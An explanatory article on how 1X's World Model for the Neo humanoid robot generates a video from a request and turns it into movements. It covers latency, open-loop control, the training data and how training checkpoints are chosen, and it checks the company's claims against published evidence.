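# How 1X's World Model turns a prompt into Neo robot actions

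## What did 1X announce in January 2026?

1X is a robotics company that makes Neo, a humanoid robot for the home. On 12 January 2026 it announced the 1X World Model (1XWM), a system that uses generated video to control Neo. When a person makes a request in ordinary words, one model generates a clip of about five seconds in which Neo does the task. A second model works out which movements would produce that clip, and Neo carries them out. 1X (2026) explained the method in a technical post, *From Video to Action*. In a press release the same day, 1X (2026) said Neo could now turn "any request into an AI capability on demand".

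Bernt Børnich founded 1X in 2014 as Halodi Robotics, and it built its first robots in Norway. Eric Jang joined in 2022 as its only employee in California. In *leaving 1x* (2026), he recalls that the company then had about 40 people in Norway and two in Texas. By the time he left, days after the announcement, it had hundreds of people, and its main operations had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Jang writes that the company deliberately bet on video models because they learn from data not very different from what a robot has to learn, and they generalize surprisingly well.

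When 1X presented 1XWM, no buyer had yet received a Neo on which to try it. 1X had opened preorders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 for a robot or $499 a month, and according to its *NEO Factory* (2026), it took orders for 10,000 robots, a year's production, in five days. In April 2026 it was sending robots from its new Californian factory mainly to its own staff for testing. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called Neo "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, and Børnich was promising deliveries to homes before the end of the year.

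### From a request to a movement

One of the tasks in 1X's post is pulling a tissue out of a box. The system starts with the request and a starting frame, which is a picture of the current scene from Neo's camera. From these, the video model generates a continuation of the scene in which Neo reaches out, takes hold of the tissue and pulls.

That clip's pixels show where the hand goes, but they don't include the joint angles or motor commands Neo needs to carry out the motion. The second model, an inverse dynamics model (IDM), takes two images of Neo from slightly different moments and estimates the movements that led from the first to the second. Repeating this along the whole clip produces a sequence of movements, which Neo then performs. The process takes more than ten seconds before Neo begins to move.

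In the post, 1X credits two earlier research systems, UniPi and DreamGen, with the same basic sequence of steps. 1X added its own humanoid and the training that adapts those steps to it. The company argues that video of people is more useful for a robot with a humanlike body, because Neo can physically copy much of what people do on film.

### Policies, Redwood and teleoperation

Roboticists use the word "policy" for the part of a robot's software that decides how the robot moves next, based on what it perceives and any instruction it has been given. 1XWM is an unusual policy because it first generates a video of the robot moving, then works out the movements from that video.

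Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already recognize a mug or understand an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". They add a part that outputs robot movements and train the result on recordings of robots. 1X cites π0.6, Helix and GR00T N1.5 as examples. It argues that these models learn more about what is in a picture than about how things move, and that they need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot recordings.

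1X had built a model of this kind itself. *Redwood AI* (2025) introduced Redwood in June 2025 as the model 1X would deploy to homes, for jobs such as fetching objects, opening doors and moving around the house. Redwood turns the instruction, the camera images and a record of the robot's joint positions and forces directly into commands for the arms, hands, pelvis and legs. It has only 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it can run on Neo's own processor about five times a second, even where the internet connection is poor. To make up for the model's small size, 1X also trained it to estimate where Neo's hands and the relevant objects are in the image.

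The video model in 1XWM has 14 billion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as Redwood, and runs on a server. It is unclear how the two systems share the work. 1X did not mention Redwood in the January post. On its research page, 1X says 1XWM now serves as Neo's "cognitive core", but the repair site iFixit lists Redwood as the model Neo uses.

Much of the data for policies like Redwood comes from teleoperation, in which a remote human controls the robot while it records what it sees and does. Owners can also schedule a 1X employee to guide Neo through a chore this way. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that Neo would not be fully autonomous at first and that operators would control it. This has raised privacy concerns. Viewers can tell little about Neo's software from a clip of it doing housework unless they know whether a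 person was steering. 1X presents the January demonstrations as autonomous.

Its central claim is that Neo can do tasks for which it had no such recordings. Researchers call a task in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. The recordings of Neo that 1X used to train the video model consisted almost entirely of picking things up and putting them down, so relative to those recordings, grabbing a bag of chips is in-distribution and ironing a shirt is out-of-distribution. (The IDM learned from a larger and more mixed set of recordings, which included random movements that served no task.) 1X writes in the press release that Neo ironed a shirt and opened a sliding door "without any prior examples in its dataset", but this can hardly cover the internet video also used to train the model, in which people presumably iron shirts and open doors all the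 time. The claim is that knowledge from those videos carried over to a robot that had never practised the task, not that the robot handled something absent from all of its training.

### How a video model makes a clip

1X describes its video model as a text-conditioned diffusion model, which means that it generates video by removing noise under the guidance of a text. In training, developers take a real clip with its caption, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network estimate what the clip looked like underneath. In one common version the mixture is

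noisy clip = (1 − s) × real clip + s × noise

where s runs from 0, the untouched clip, to 1, pure noise. The network practises on a vast number of clips at every level of s.

To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise, at s = 1. The network estimates what clip might be under the noise, and the program moves a small way towards that estimate, which lowers s slightly. Repeating this many times turns the noise into a video. The broad layout and large motions tend to settle early, and fine detail appears late.

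At every step, the network receives the prompt in numerical form along with the noisy clip. Because it was trained on captioned clips, its estimates lean towards videos that match the prompt. In 1XWM, the starting frame also guides the process, so the clip continues from Neo's actual surroundings rather than invented ones.

Because the initial noise is random, the same prompt and starting frame produce a different clip each time, and some clips are wrong. 1X found that the prompt "pull tissue" occasionally produced a video of Neo picking up the whole box. A clip can also look convincing but get a distance or point of contact slightly wrong. Nobody would notice this in an ordinary video, but it matters here because the robot will act on the clip.

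### An older name for a different system

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, given an instruction or an action. The term is broad, and 1X had already used the name "1X World Model" twice for something else.

Monas and Jang (2024), in *1X World Model*, presented a learned simulator for EVE, the company's earlier humanoid. They gave it a few starting images and a proposed series of movements, and it generated video of what would follow. They wanted it for testing, because a robot that can do a thousand tasks needs a thousand tests after every change to its software. Test results can also change over time. One of their T-shirt-folding models got worse over 50 days, which they present as an example of what small changes in background or lighting can do.

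In June 2025, 1X (2025) extended the idea to Neo. Testing a single policy in varied homes took days to weeks, and one round of training could yield dozens of candidates. The new system took a few real frames and the movements a candidate policy proposed, then predicted the resulting video and scored whether the attempt would succeed. The scores were useful for comparing policies because one that scored clearly higher was also likely to do better on the robot, although the margins did not always match. The accompanying technical report measured how often the model correctly predicted success or failure, with 50% being chance. On a task of moving objects between shelves, adding data from a different task raised this accuracy from 63% to 71%. 1X calculated that a model with 70% accuracy could pick the better of two policies nine times out of ten if their real success rates differed by 15 percentage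 points. It did not state how many predicted attempts this takes. If the errors fall equally on successes and failures, the 15-point gap shrinks to six in the predictions, and a comparison would need somewhat over 200 predicted attempts per policy. Running that many attempts is far less work on a computer than on a physical robot. The model performed poorly on objects missing from its training data, a problem on which 1X claimed progress in January 2026.

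The evaluator needed another system to supply the movements first, so it could not control Neo by itself. 1XWM starts with words and generates the movements as its last step.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVE simulator, September 2024 | Starting images, robot movements | Video | Testing policies |
| Redwood, June 2025 | Camera images, joint positions and forces, instruction | Movements | Controlling EVE and Neo |
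| Neo evaluator, June 2025 | Starting frames, robot movements | Video and success score | Testing policies |
| 1XWM, January 2026 | Starting frame, instruction | Video, then movements | Controlling Neo |

The shared name makes the two easy to confuse, especially since 1X also abbreviated the evaluator to "1XWM". The 71% above is the accuracy of a prediction, not the rate at which Neo completes chores.

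### What 1X published

The technical post is the main source for how well the system works. It shows generated videos beside recordings of the real attempts, and charts success rates from 30 attempts at each task. It also compares versions of the model that 1X trained with and without particular ingredients. 1X chose the tasks, ran the trials and counted the successes, but it included unfavourable results, including a chart showing no successes at pouring cereal or drawing a smiley face.

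In the press release, 1X researcher Daniel Ho promises that people can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", but the release gives no success rates. The research page invites people to ask Neo anything and watch it "attempt" the task, a more cautious wording that fits the charts much better.

Press coverage added little evidence. The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) repeated the company's statements and quotations without independently testing the robot. 1X says that internet video is used to train the model before Neo receives any request, and that the only video involved in a request is the one the model generates. eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) says Neo learns from internet video "much like humans do", which could wrongly suggest that the robot looks up a clip of a chore and copies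 it.

The January post doesn't link to a technical paper or to the model weights, which outsiders would need to run the system themselves. 1X had shared more about its earlier systems. In 2024 it released over 100 hours of robot video and several baseline models for a public competition, and it later offered a technical report on the 2025 evaluator for download. *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025), written by outside researchers in response to the competition, describes adapting an existing video model to predict what the robot's camera would see next. The paper has "1X World Model Challenge" in its subtitle and predates the January system by three months.

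## What happens between a request and Neo's movement?

In one of the demonstrations 1X released in January, Neo packs a lunch box. The prompt was "pack this orange into the lunchbox", according to RoboHorizon's *1X's NEO Robot Learns by Watching Videos, Not Tedious Training* (2026), though 1X's own text mentions only the lunch box. The orange is a good example because a person could pack it in one short movement.

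### The prompt and the picture

1X writes in its technical post that its team sends a prompt from "our frontend", the program where someone enters the request, to a "model inference server", which runs the trained model to get a result. This describes how 1X's staff used the system, and the app customers receive may work differently.

In the press release, 1X says that users can give the prompt by voice or text. The technical post covers only text, and 1X has not documented a speech step for 1XWM. In 2025, it described one for its earlier model, Redwood. A language model that takes in and produces speech works out from the conversation what the user wants Neo to do, and a second program turns that goal into a list of numbers for Redwood. Both run outside the robot. 1XWM could reuse that language model, since a spoken goal is easy to pass on as text, but 1X doesn't say whether it does.

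It is also unclear whether the video model receives the user's exact words. 1X trained it on detailed descriptions because many of the original labels were too brief. A short request such as "pack this orange into the lunchbox" resembles the original labels, so the system might work better if another model first expanded it to describe which hand reaches where. 1X does not mention doing this for live requests.

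The server also needs the starting frame to identify "this orange". The frame shows the orange, the open lunch box and perhaps Neo's hands, but nothing behind the cereal packet or beyond the edge of the picture. A still image also can't show whether something is moving. If the orange is rolling slowly when the camera captures it, the frame gives the video model little evidence that the roll should continue.

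The video model runs on a server, so Neo has to send the server a picture of the user's kitchen for every action. The video model also needs a working connection, whereas Redwood can compute movements without one.

### The work on the server

The video model takes 11 seconds to generate a five-second clip, even with several graphics processors (GPUs) working together. A standard diffusion model removes noise from the whole clip at once, so the first second of video isn't ready much before the last. Neo therefore can't start reaching for the orange while the server finishes the rest of the clip.

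1X built this multi-GPU setup with Verda, a company that rents out computing power and helps customers run AI models efficiently. On its page *Inference API for SOTA AI Models*, Verda lists 1X among its "customers and partners" and offers to develop custom inference systems with clients. Neither company has published the number or type of GPUs used to reach the 11-second time. They also don't say whether Verda's machines run the model each time Neo gets a request or Verda's engineers only helped write the software.

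1X gives no cost per action either. Verda charges $0.20 per video for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, another video prediction model with 14 billion parameters. At that price, Neo's $499 monthly subscription would cover about 2,500 clips, or just under three and a half hours of movement at five seconds each. This is a retail price for a different model, whose videos may differ in length, and 1X may well pay much less. Still, generating a video for every few seconds of housework could be expensive for a robot that works all day.

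Once the clip exists, the IDM takes another second to extract the movements. 1X doesn't say where the IDM runs. It writes that the inference server "will then execute the action on-robot", which suggests that the server runs both models and sends Neo the finished movements. In the press release, 1X calls the IDM "built-in", but that could mean either inside Neo or part of the software.

Neo has its own computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor, which runs large neural networks for perception, reasoning and control, according to 1X's *Developing NEO’s AI Using NVIDIA’s Robotics Platform* (March 2026). 1X argues there for running models on the robot so that it can respond quickly and rely less on outside computers, but doesn't say it has moved 1XWM onto the robot.

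### Neo carries out the plan

Neo now has a planned series of movements: extend the arm, close the hand around the orange, lift, move sideways, lower and open the hand. It also has to stay upright throughout. 1X describes a controller in its account of Neo's walking software that takes movement targets from Redwood or a human operator and follows them while keeping Neo balanced. 1X trained the controller in simulation, varying friction, mass and sensor noise so that it would work in the real world. The account is about Redwood, but 1XWM probably relies on the same controller or a similar one.

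A controller of this kind keeps responding to the robot's body, so if Neo's elbow bumps the counter, the controller can shift weight to keep Neo standing. But it follows the targets it receives and doesn't check whether the hand has closed around an orange. In the January system, only the video model connects the request with what the camera sees, and it finishes running before Neo moves.

### Seventeen seconds for five seconds of movement

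1X's two published figures add up to a wait of at least 12 seconds before Neo begins to move. The movement takes about five more seconds, so putting the orange in the lunch box takes at least 17 seconds. These totals leave out speech recognition, network delays and the time needed to capture and upload the picture, for which 1X gives no figures.

The waits add up in a longer job. A chore that needs 60 seconds of movement consists of 12 five-second actions. If each action has to finish before the server starts on the next, the chore takes 12 × 17 = 204 seconds, and Neo stands still for 144 of them.

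The server could shorten this by generating the next clip while Neo performs the current one. Some other developers' systems overlap computing and movement in this way. Each clip would still take 12 seconds to prepare, but the five seconds of movement would add to the total only after the last clip. The total would fall to 12 × 12 + 5 = 149 seconds. To remove the pauses, the server would have to prepare each clip in the five seconds while Neo performs the previous one, 2.4 times as fast as it does now.

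But overlapping would require the server to start the second clip before Neo had finished the first movement, with no photograph of the result. The server could start from the last frame of the generated video instead, but that frame shows the orange where it was supposed to end up. If Neo had dropped it, the next clip would start with the orange in the wrong place.

The January figures may be out of date. In June 2026, 1X (2026) announced the 1X World Model Lab, a research group that will train its own video models from scratch instead of adapting existing ones. In the announcement, 1X promises faster progress towards full autonomy but gives no new timing figures for 1XWM.

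### What if the cup moves?

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), the paper on UniPi, one of the systems 1X followed, describes two ways a robot can follow a plan. In closed-loop control, the system makes a new plan after each step, using what the robot now sees. In open-loop control, it makes one plan and the robot carries out every step. All the UniPi experiments used open-loop control because it needed less computing.

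The procedure 1X describes for 1XWM is open loop, although 1X doesn't use that term. Neo executes the extracted movements directly, and 1X lists "closed-loop replanning" among the improvements it still wants to make.

Suppose you ask Neo to pick up a cup, and three seconds after the camera captures the starting frame, someone slides the cup a hand's width to the left. The server keeps working on a video in which the cup is in its old place. After 12 seconds, Neo reaches for that place, closes its empty hand, and makes the lifting motion. Neo's camera may well have recorded the change, but 1X doesn't describe any step that feeds the new image into the plan.

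Even in an empty room, the orange may roll away if Neo's fingers touch it slightly off-centre, and Neo will still carry out the rest of the movement. The plan also can't correct an error in the video, such as a hand that closes a centimetre too soon.

Tasks involving people are more delicate, and 1X's press release lists brushing a person's hair among Neo's new abilities. By the time Neo finishes a five-second stroke, the picture it based the movement on is at least 17 seconds old. If the person doesn't keep their head nearly still for that long, the brush will go to where their head was before. Neo's soft, yielding build should make a collision gentler, but it won't redirect the brush. Neither the post nor the press release describes a safeguard that would stop the movement if the person turned around.

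1X's claim in the press release that Neo copes with extreme variability, "maintaining composure amid rapid environmental shifts", is therefore hard to accept as written. Every clip begins with a new picture, so the system can, at least in principle, adapt to a room that has changed since the last request, such as one with a messier counter or dimmer light. But a rapid change after the starting frame has no effect on the planned movement.

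### Why speed alone isn't enough

At the end of the post, 1X says faster inference is the way to handle reactive and contact-heavy tasks. A reactive task requires a response to something as it happens, such as catching the orange as it rolls towards the edge of the counter. At half a metre per second, the orange would cross 60 centimetres of counter in 1.2 seconds. Even if 1XWM were ten times as fast, it would only just be ready to move as the orange fell. Redwood updates its commands about five times a second, so it would have around six chances to respond.

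A picture leaves out much of what the robot needs to know for tasks that involve contact. Neo can't see from the starting frame how stiff the lunch box lid is. A person closing it would press, feel it resist and push harder. 1XWM has to determine the whole movement before Neo touches the lid, and it can't use the outcome until the next clip.

1X defines reaction time as the delay between the prompt and the action. Faster inference would shorten that delay, leaving less time for the cup to move before Neo starts. But if the system still planned five seconds at once, Neo couldn't adjust during those five seconds. For Neo to adjust mid-movement, the system would also have to replan by taking a new picture partway through and replacing the rest of the movement.

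At the January speed, if Neo stopped after every second of movement to wait for a new clip, each second of movement would take 13 seconds, and the 60-second chore would take 13 minutes. Longer clips would mean fewer pauses, but Neo would act on an old picture for longer, so replanning only becomes practical once inference is much faster.

1X wants to combine replanning with memory for tasks longer than five seconds because of drift, partial observability and recovery. Drift is the build-up of small errors. If Neo ends each movement a centimetre from where the video put it, and every new plan assumes the previous one went perfectly, its hand could soon be well away from the lunch box. Taking a new picture before each clip prevents much of this by showing where the hand really is.

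New pictures can also help Neo recover from a failure. If the orange falls onto the counter, the next starting frame shows it there, and the video model can generate a video of Neo trying again to pick it up. Without replanning, someone has to notice the failure and repeat the request.

Partial observability means that the camera captures only part of the situation. For example, the orange is out of sight once Neo has put it in the lunch box and closed the lid. If the system receives only the latest image and the request "pack my lunch", it can't determine whether the orange is already inside, so it might add a second one or open the box again. It needs a record of earlier images or completed steps.

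Someone or something also has to choose each five-second action. "Pack my lunch" could be split into "put the orange in the box", then "add the sandwich", then "close the lid". Alternatively, the server could repeat the original request with a new picture each time, and the video model would have to infer what remains. 1X describes neither approach in the January post and doesn't explain how the system would detect that the chore was finished.

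### Were the demonstrations single clips?

1X doesn't say whether any of its demonstrations joined several clips or used a series of prompts. It does write that, apart from one experiment with pulling a tissue, its results use "a single generation per attempt", meaning that it didn't generate several videos for the same attempt and choose the best. The phrase would be a strange way to describe an attempt made of many clips, so the most natural reading is that each attempt was one five-second action. However, the remark doesn't clearly cover the demonstration videos, and 1X could have edited those to remove the waits between actions.

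Five seconds is enough time to put one orange in a lunch box but not to iron a shirt, another task 1X tested. If each attempt was a single clip, success at ironing probably means that Neo moved the iron across the fabric once or twice and left most of the shirt creased.

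## How does a model trained on internet video learn to picture Neo?

Neo carries out the movements in the clip, so the clip has to show Neo as seen through its camera. General text-to-video models such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora don't do this reliably. 1X calls their videos strikingly realistic but considers the models unsuitable for controlling a robot without further training.

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a small experiment in which Veo 3.1 received one picture of a robot arm near a toaster and a prompt to push the toaster's lever, then pick up an orange. In the resulting video, the motion is smooth, the background stays still, and the arm goes to the toaster and the orange in the right order. But almost at once the arm turns into a different robot with fewer joints, and its pincer-like gripper becomes a four-fingered hand. The lever never goes all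 the way down, and at some points the arm seems to be pulling it up. Nobody could turn this video into commands for the real arm, which has no fingers. This was a single attempt with an unpolished prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often Veo fails.

### Three ways a clip can fail

1X lists three things a generated video has to get right before a robot can use it.

One is the camera's viewpoint, including depth. If the prompt is to pick up a cup and the video moves round to a side view, as a film might, the hand's position in the picture no longer corresponds to its position in front of Neo. Depth errors are harder to notice, because a cup 8 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres from the camera fills as much of the picture as a cup 10 centimetres wide at 50 centimetres. *KinoGen* (2026), which describes a method for making training motions for humanoids from generated video, also notes that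 movement towards or away from the camera is ambiguous from a single view, especially for hands and objects. 1X's adapted model still has this weakness. Neo sometimes reaches too far or not far enough when the generated video shows a success. 1X suggests adding depth data or a second viewpoint.

The movement also has to be one that Neo's body can make, within the limits of its joints and motors. A clip fails if Neo's elbow bends backwards or its forearm grows a few centimetres to reach the cup. Such errors are common enough to matter. *Veo-Act* (2026) describes a system that combines general video models with a VLA. In 90 simulated attempts it failed 28 times, and 21 of those failures began with a bad video. Seven of the 21 videos showed a badly deformed hand, eight contained objects that weren't in the scene, and eight involved the wrong object. (Some had more than one fault.)

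Finally, the events in the video have to be physically possible. 1X's example of an impossible event is an object that teleports. If the cup jumps into Neo's hand before the fingers reach it, the real Neo will make the same motion but won't pick up the cup.

General models have improved since January, but unevenly. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 video models 300 robot scenes, each with a starting image and an instruction. They judged the clips with a separate model they had trained on human ratings. For the three leading video models, at least 99% of clips kept the robot's parts connected and its joints within their limits. All 13 models did worst at showing objects move for a proper reason, such as a hand touching them, and at showing objects rest and fall as they should. Even the three leaders got these right in only 83% to 86% of clips. The best models may now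 be less likely to change the robot's shape, as happened in the Veo video, but contact matters most when Neo has to pick something up.

### From web video to video of Neo

1X adapts its video model in stages, each with less video than the last and closer to what Neo's camera records.

| Stage | Training video | Amount | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Video from the web | Not published | How people and objects look and move, and which words describe them |
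| Mid-training | Human egocentric video | 900 hours | Hands doing tasks, seen by the person doing them |
| Fine-tuning | Recordings of Neo | 70 hours | Neo's appearance and the way its body moves |

1X has not named the base model, which it describes only as "a 14B generative video model". The size doesn't identify it, because NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 and the open model Wan 2.1 both come in that size. Wan 2.1 is a reasonable guess, since it was the base for most of the robot experiments in DreamGen, one of the two systems whose method 1X followed. Without the name, outsiders can't check what the base model could already do before 1X trained it on Neo, and it may have already seen plenty of humanoid robots.

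Web video mostly shows people from the outside, whereas Neo's camera shows a counter with two hands reaching into the picture. A head-mounted camera records the same view when a person cooks or tidies up, and the model learns it from the 900 hours of egocentric video. That is little by current standards. NVIDIA reports that another robot model, Being-H0.7, was trained on 200,000 hours.

After mid-training, the model could generate videos of general manipulation, but 1X writes that it still struggled to show Neo performing tasks. 1X doesn't describe the errors. The model may have shown human hands instead of Neo's, since nearly all the hands in the footage were human.

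The 70 hours of Neo recordings then adapt the model to this robot. 1X doesn't report results for the model without them, but Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of similar training in *DREAMGEN*. They used Wan 2.1 to generate videos of GR1, another humanoid, handling new objects. According to an AI model that judged the videos, none showed GR1 completing the instruction before fine-tuning on recordings of GR1, and 72% did afterward. With a second AI judge, the share rose from 2% to 58%.

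More fine-tuning isn't always better. It changes the parameters that hold what the model learned from the web, so too much training on Neo moving objects around a table could erase what the model had learned about ironing. Jang and colleagues reduced this risk with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the adapted table is

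W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. For a W of 5,000 by 5,000, which holds 25 million numbers, B and A could have 160,000 between them. The correction can shift the model towards a new robot but has limited room to rewrite everything else. Even so, the best amount of fine-tuning differed from one combination of model and data to the next. 1X doesn't say whether it used LoRA or retrained all 14 billion parameters.

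By June 2026, 1X no longer wanted to leave robot data until the end of training. When it announced its World Model Lab, 1X wrote that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem" and that its models should train on the most important data from the beginning. It plans to combine web video, human egocentric video, simulation, teleoperation recordings and Neo's own experience. This is a criticism of the January recipe, in which Neo data comes last, but the announcement contains no experiment comparing the two approaches.

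### Seventy hours of mostly picking and placing

1X divided the Neo recordings into segments and labelled each by its action. In its chart, picking up accounts for 69.4% of segments, placing for 29.3% and everything else for 1.3%, though the caption gives the total for picking and placing as 98.5% rather than 98.7%. If the segments were all about the same length, everything other than picking and placing would come to less than an hour of video.

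1X also filtered the recordings for tabletop work in which Neo's hands are visible. This gives the model many clear views of the hands it has to generate, but few or none of Neo crouching or reaching for a high shelf.

Even so, the recordings of picking and placing include reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and letting go, which make up much of housework. To iron a shirt, Neo has to grasp the iron as it would any other object, and only the strokes across the fabric are new.

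Jang and colleagues had already shown that such a narrow set of recordings can be enough. They fine-tuned a video model on 2,884 recordings of GR1 picking things up and putting them down, then prompted it for other actions, such as opening a microwave or watering flowers. They used the generated videos to train a policy instead of having the robot follow each one directly, as 1X does. On 14 new tasks the policy scored 43.2% on average, against 11.2% for one trained only on the original recordings. (Both figures include partial credit, for example for picking up a bottle without pouring from it.)

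### Longer captions

A video model also needs to learn which words go with which movements. The short labels in many egocentric datasets don't help much, because a label like "wash dish" leaves out which hand holds the plate and what the other hand does with the sponge. 1X therefore used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to write more detailed captions for training, a step it calls caption upsampling. 1X doesn't publish any examples, but "wash dish" might become "the left hand holds a white plate under the tap while the right hand moves a sponge over it in circles".

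1X says detailed captions should help because they tell the model more about the motion and resemble the text the base model was trained on. 1X found that they improved the generated videos.

The idea comes from image generation. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe how OpenAI used it for its image generator DALL-E 3. They found that captions from the web often leave out the background, the number and position of objects, and their colours, and that some are just advertisements. So they trained a captioning model and compared three image generators trained on the same pictures. One learned from the original captions, one from a mix with 95% short machine-written captions, and one from a mix with 95% long ones. They then measured how well 50,000 images from each generator matched their descriptions. Both kinds of machine-written caption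 improved the match slightly when the team used the original captions as descriptions, and clearly when it used detailed ones.

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. It kept some originals because a generator can come to depend on patterns in a captioning model's output, such as starting every caption with "a". 1X doesn't say whether it kept any of the short labels.

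A generator trained on long descriptions does worse with short prompts, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand people's prompts first. They use "upsample" for this step, whereas 1X uses it for rewriting the training captions. The same weakness could affect short requests to Neo, such as "pull tissue".

Machine-written captions can also be wrong. If the vision-language model generates "left hand" for a video of a person using their right hand, the video model is trained on that error. 1X gives no error rate for its captions.

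### Choosing a version by its movements

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best, so 1X needs a way to choose between them.

1X can't reliably choose a checkpoint by how good its videos look. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) reports tests in which researchers turned generated videos into robot movements and ran them in simulation. Realistic videos did not always lead to successful movements, often because the contact or geometry was slightly wrong. *KineBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, World-in-World, for the same conclusion.

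1X compares movements instead. It starts with a recording of Neo for which it knows the true movements and has the checkpoint generate a video of what comes next. The IDM, which 1X trained on 400 hours of robot data, estimates the movements in that video, and 1X measures how far they are from the true ones.

For this it uses dynamic time warping, a way to compare two sequences that may run at different speeds. The post doesn't include a formula, but the standard method works as follows. Let x₁, x₂, … be the true sequence and y₁, y₂, … the one from the generated video. D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i true values with the first j generated ones:

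D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ]

The calculation sets D(0, 0) to 0 and every other cell with a zero index to infinity. For each remaining cell, it adds the difference between the current pair of values to the smallest total among the cells one step back in the true sequence, the generated sequence or both. The final cell gives the distance between the two sequences.

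Suppose the numbers stand for the height of Neo's hand, and in the true recording it rises through 0, 1, 2, 3. In one generated video the hand starts late and goes through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Dynamic time warping matches both zeros to the first true value and everything else to its equal, so the distance is 0. In another video the hand starts on time but stops too low, at 0, 1, 2, 2. This is the grid for that video:

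| True value | Generated 0 | Generated 1 | Generated 2 | Generated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **1** |

The true sequence ends at 3 and the generated one at 2, so the distance is 1. Comparing the values moment by moment would reverse the ranking, because over the first four moments the late video is off by 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while the video that stops too low is off by only 1. When a robot reaches for a shelf, a delay is usually better than failing to reach it. Neo's real movements involve many joints, so each value is a list of numbers, and |xᵢ − yⱼ| becomes the difference between two lists.

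The method ignores speed, so a video in which Neo lifts a full mug much too fast can get a perfect score. It can also penalize good videos. Chu and colleagues point out that the same instruction and starting image allow many plausible motions, so a motion can differ from the reference video without being wrong. If Neo held a mug by its handle in the recording, a video in which it grasps the rim will score badly even if that grasp would work.

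Also, 1X can only run the comparison on tasks for which it has recordings of Neo. It doesn't say which tasks it used, but if they resembled the fine-tuning data, it was choosing the checkpoint that was best at picking and placing, which may not be the best at ironing.

The comparison also covers only Neo's movements, not the objects. If the hand moves correctly but the cup passes through its fingers, the score doesn't change. The results in *EVA* (2026) fit this concern. EVA uses an IDM during training to reward a video model for plausible robot motion. People's ratings of the resulting videos improved most for the robot's arm, by 20.9%, and only modestly for contact and object motion.

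### Does a humanlike body help?

1X argues that its hardware is part of the reason the method works. A video of someone opening a jar shows where each hand goes and in what order. A robot with a single gripper would have to open the jar differently, but Neo, with two arms and two hands, can often make the same movements. 1X also says that Neo yields under pressure somewhat like a human body, so friction, inertia and contact are often similar enough for knowledge from human video to apply. "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do," it writes. In a statement carried by The Robot Report, Børnich linked Neo's ability to learn from internet video to years of making its design as close to human as possible.

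The argument is that video models are better at generating a humanlike robot, and that such a robot is better at doing what the video shows.

Independent evidence supports the first part. Chu and colleagues found that 12 of their 13 models scored higher on scenes with robot hands than on scenes with grippers. The three leading models also did best with a view from the robot's head, which is close to Neo's own. In *RoboWM-Bench*, movements taken from videos of human hands succeeded more often than movements taken from videos of robot arms, probably because people are far more common in the training video. But *RoboWM-Bench* used different methods to extract the two kinds of movement, which could account for some of the gap.

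*ExoActor* (2026) replaces the humanoid in the starting picture with a person, because video models tend to distort robots. It then generates a video of the person doing the task and transfers the motion to the robot. 1X instead keeps Neo in the picture and uses the 70 hours of recordings to teach the model what Neo looks like.

The second part is harder to judge, because 1X didn't try the same system on a robot with a less human body. Jang and colleagues used generated video with several kinds of robot, adding it to a few real recordings of each task. Average success rose from 37% to 46.4% on the GR1 humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a small, cheap arm called the SO-100. These results show that a robot needn't look human to benefit from generated video, though they can't be used to rank the robots because the tasks differed.

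Video doesn't show forces, such as how gently a hand holds a raw egg, so even a perfectly humanlike body couldn't copy them. Neo's soft build allows for some error, but it can't supply the missing information.

People also rely on touch to correct their grip when something starts to slip. 1X says in *NEO’s Hands* (July 2026) that "vision alone is insufficient for many tasks", particularly with small, transparent, soft or hidden objects. The company's new hands can sense pressure, the point of contact and sideways force, but 1X doesn't say whether 1XWM uses these readings. Web video contains no such readings, so the model would have to learn about touch from robots or from people wearing sensors.

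The new hands have 22 independently driven movements in the fingers and palm and three more in the wrist, which should let Neo copy more of what people do in videos. But the 70 hours of recordings predate these hands and presumably show older ones, so 1X would probably need new recordings before its video model could picture the Neo it now plans to ship.

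## How are movements recovered from a generated video?

A finished clip shows Neo's arm reaching for the orange, but Neo's motors need numbers to carry out the movement. The IDM supplies them by estimating, from images of a robot at times t and t + W, the movements it made in between. Roboticists call this problem inverse dynamics. In forward prediction, a model such as 1X's evaluator for Neo instead receives an image and a series of movements and generates what the camera would record next.

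forward prediction: image at t, movements from t to t + W → image at t + W

inverse dynamics: image at t, image at t + W → movements from t to t + W

A forward model has to predict whether a nudged cup will slide or tip over, but an IDM can recover the arm's movement largely without modeling the cup, because the second image already shows where the arm ended up.

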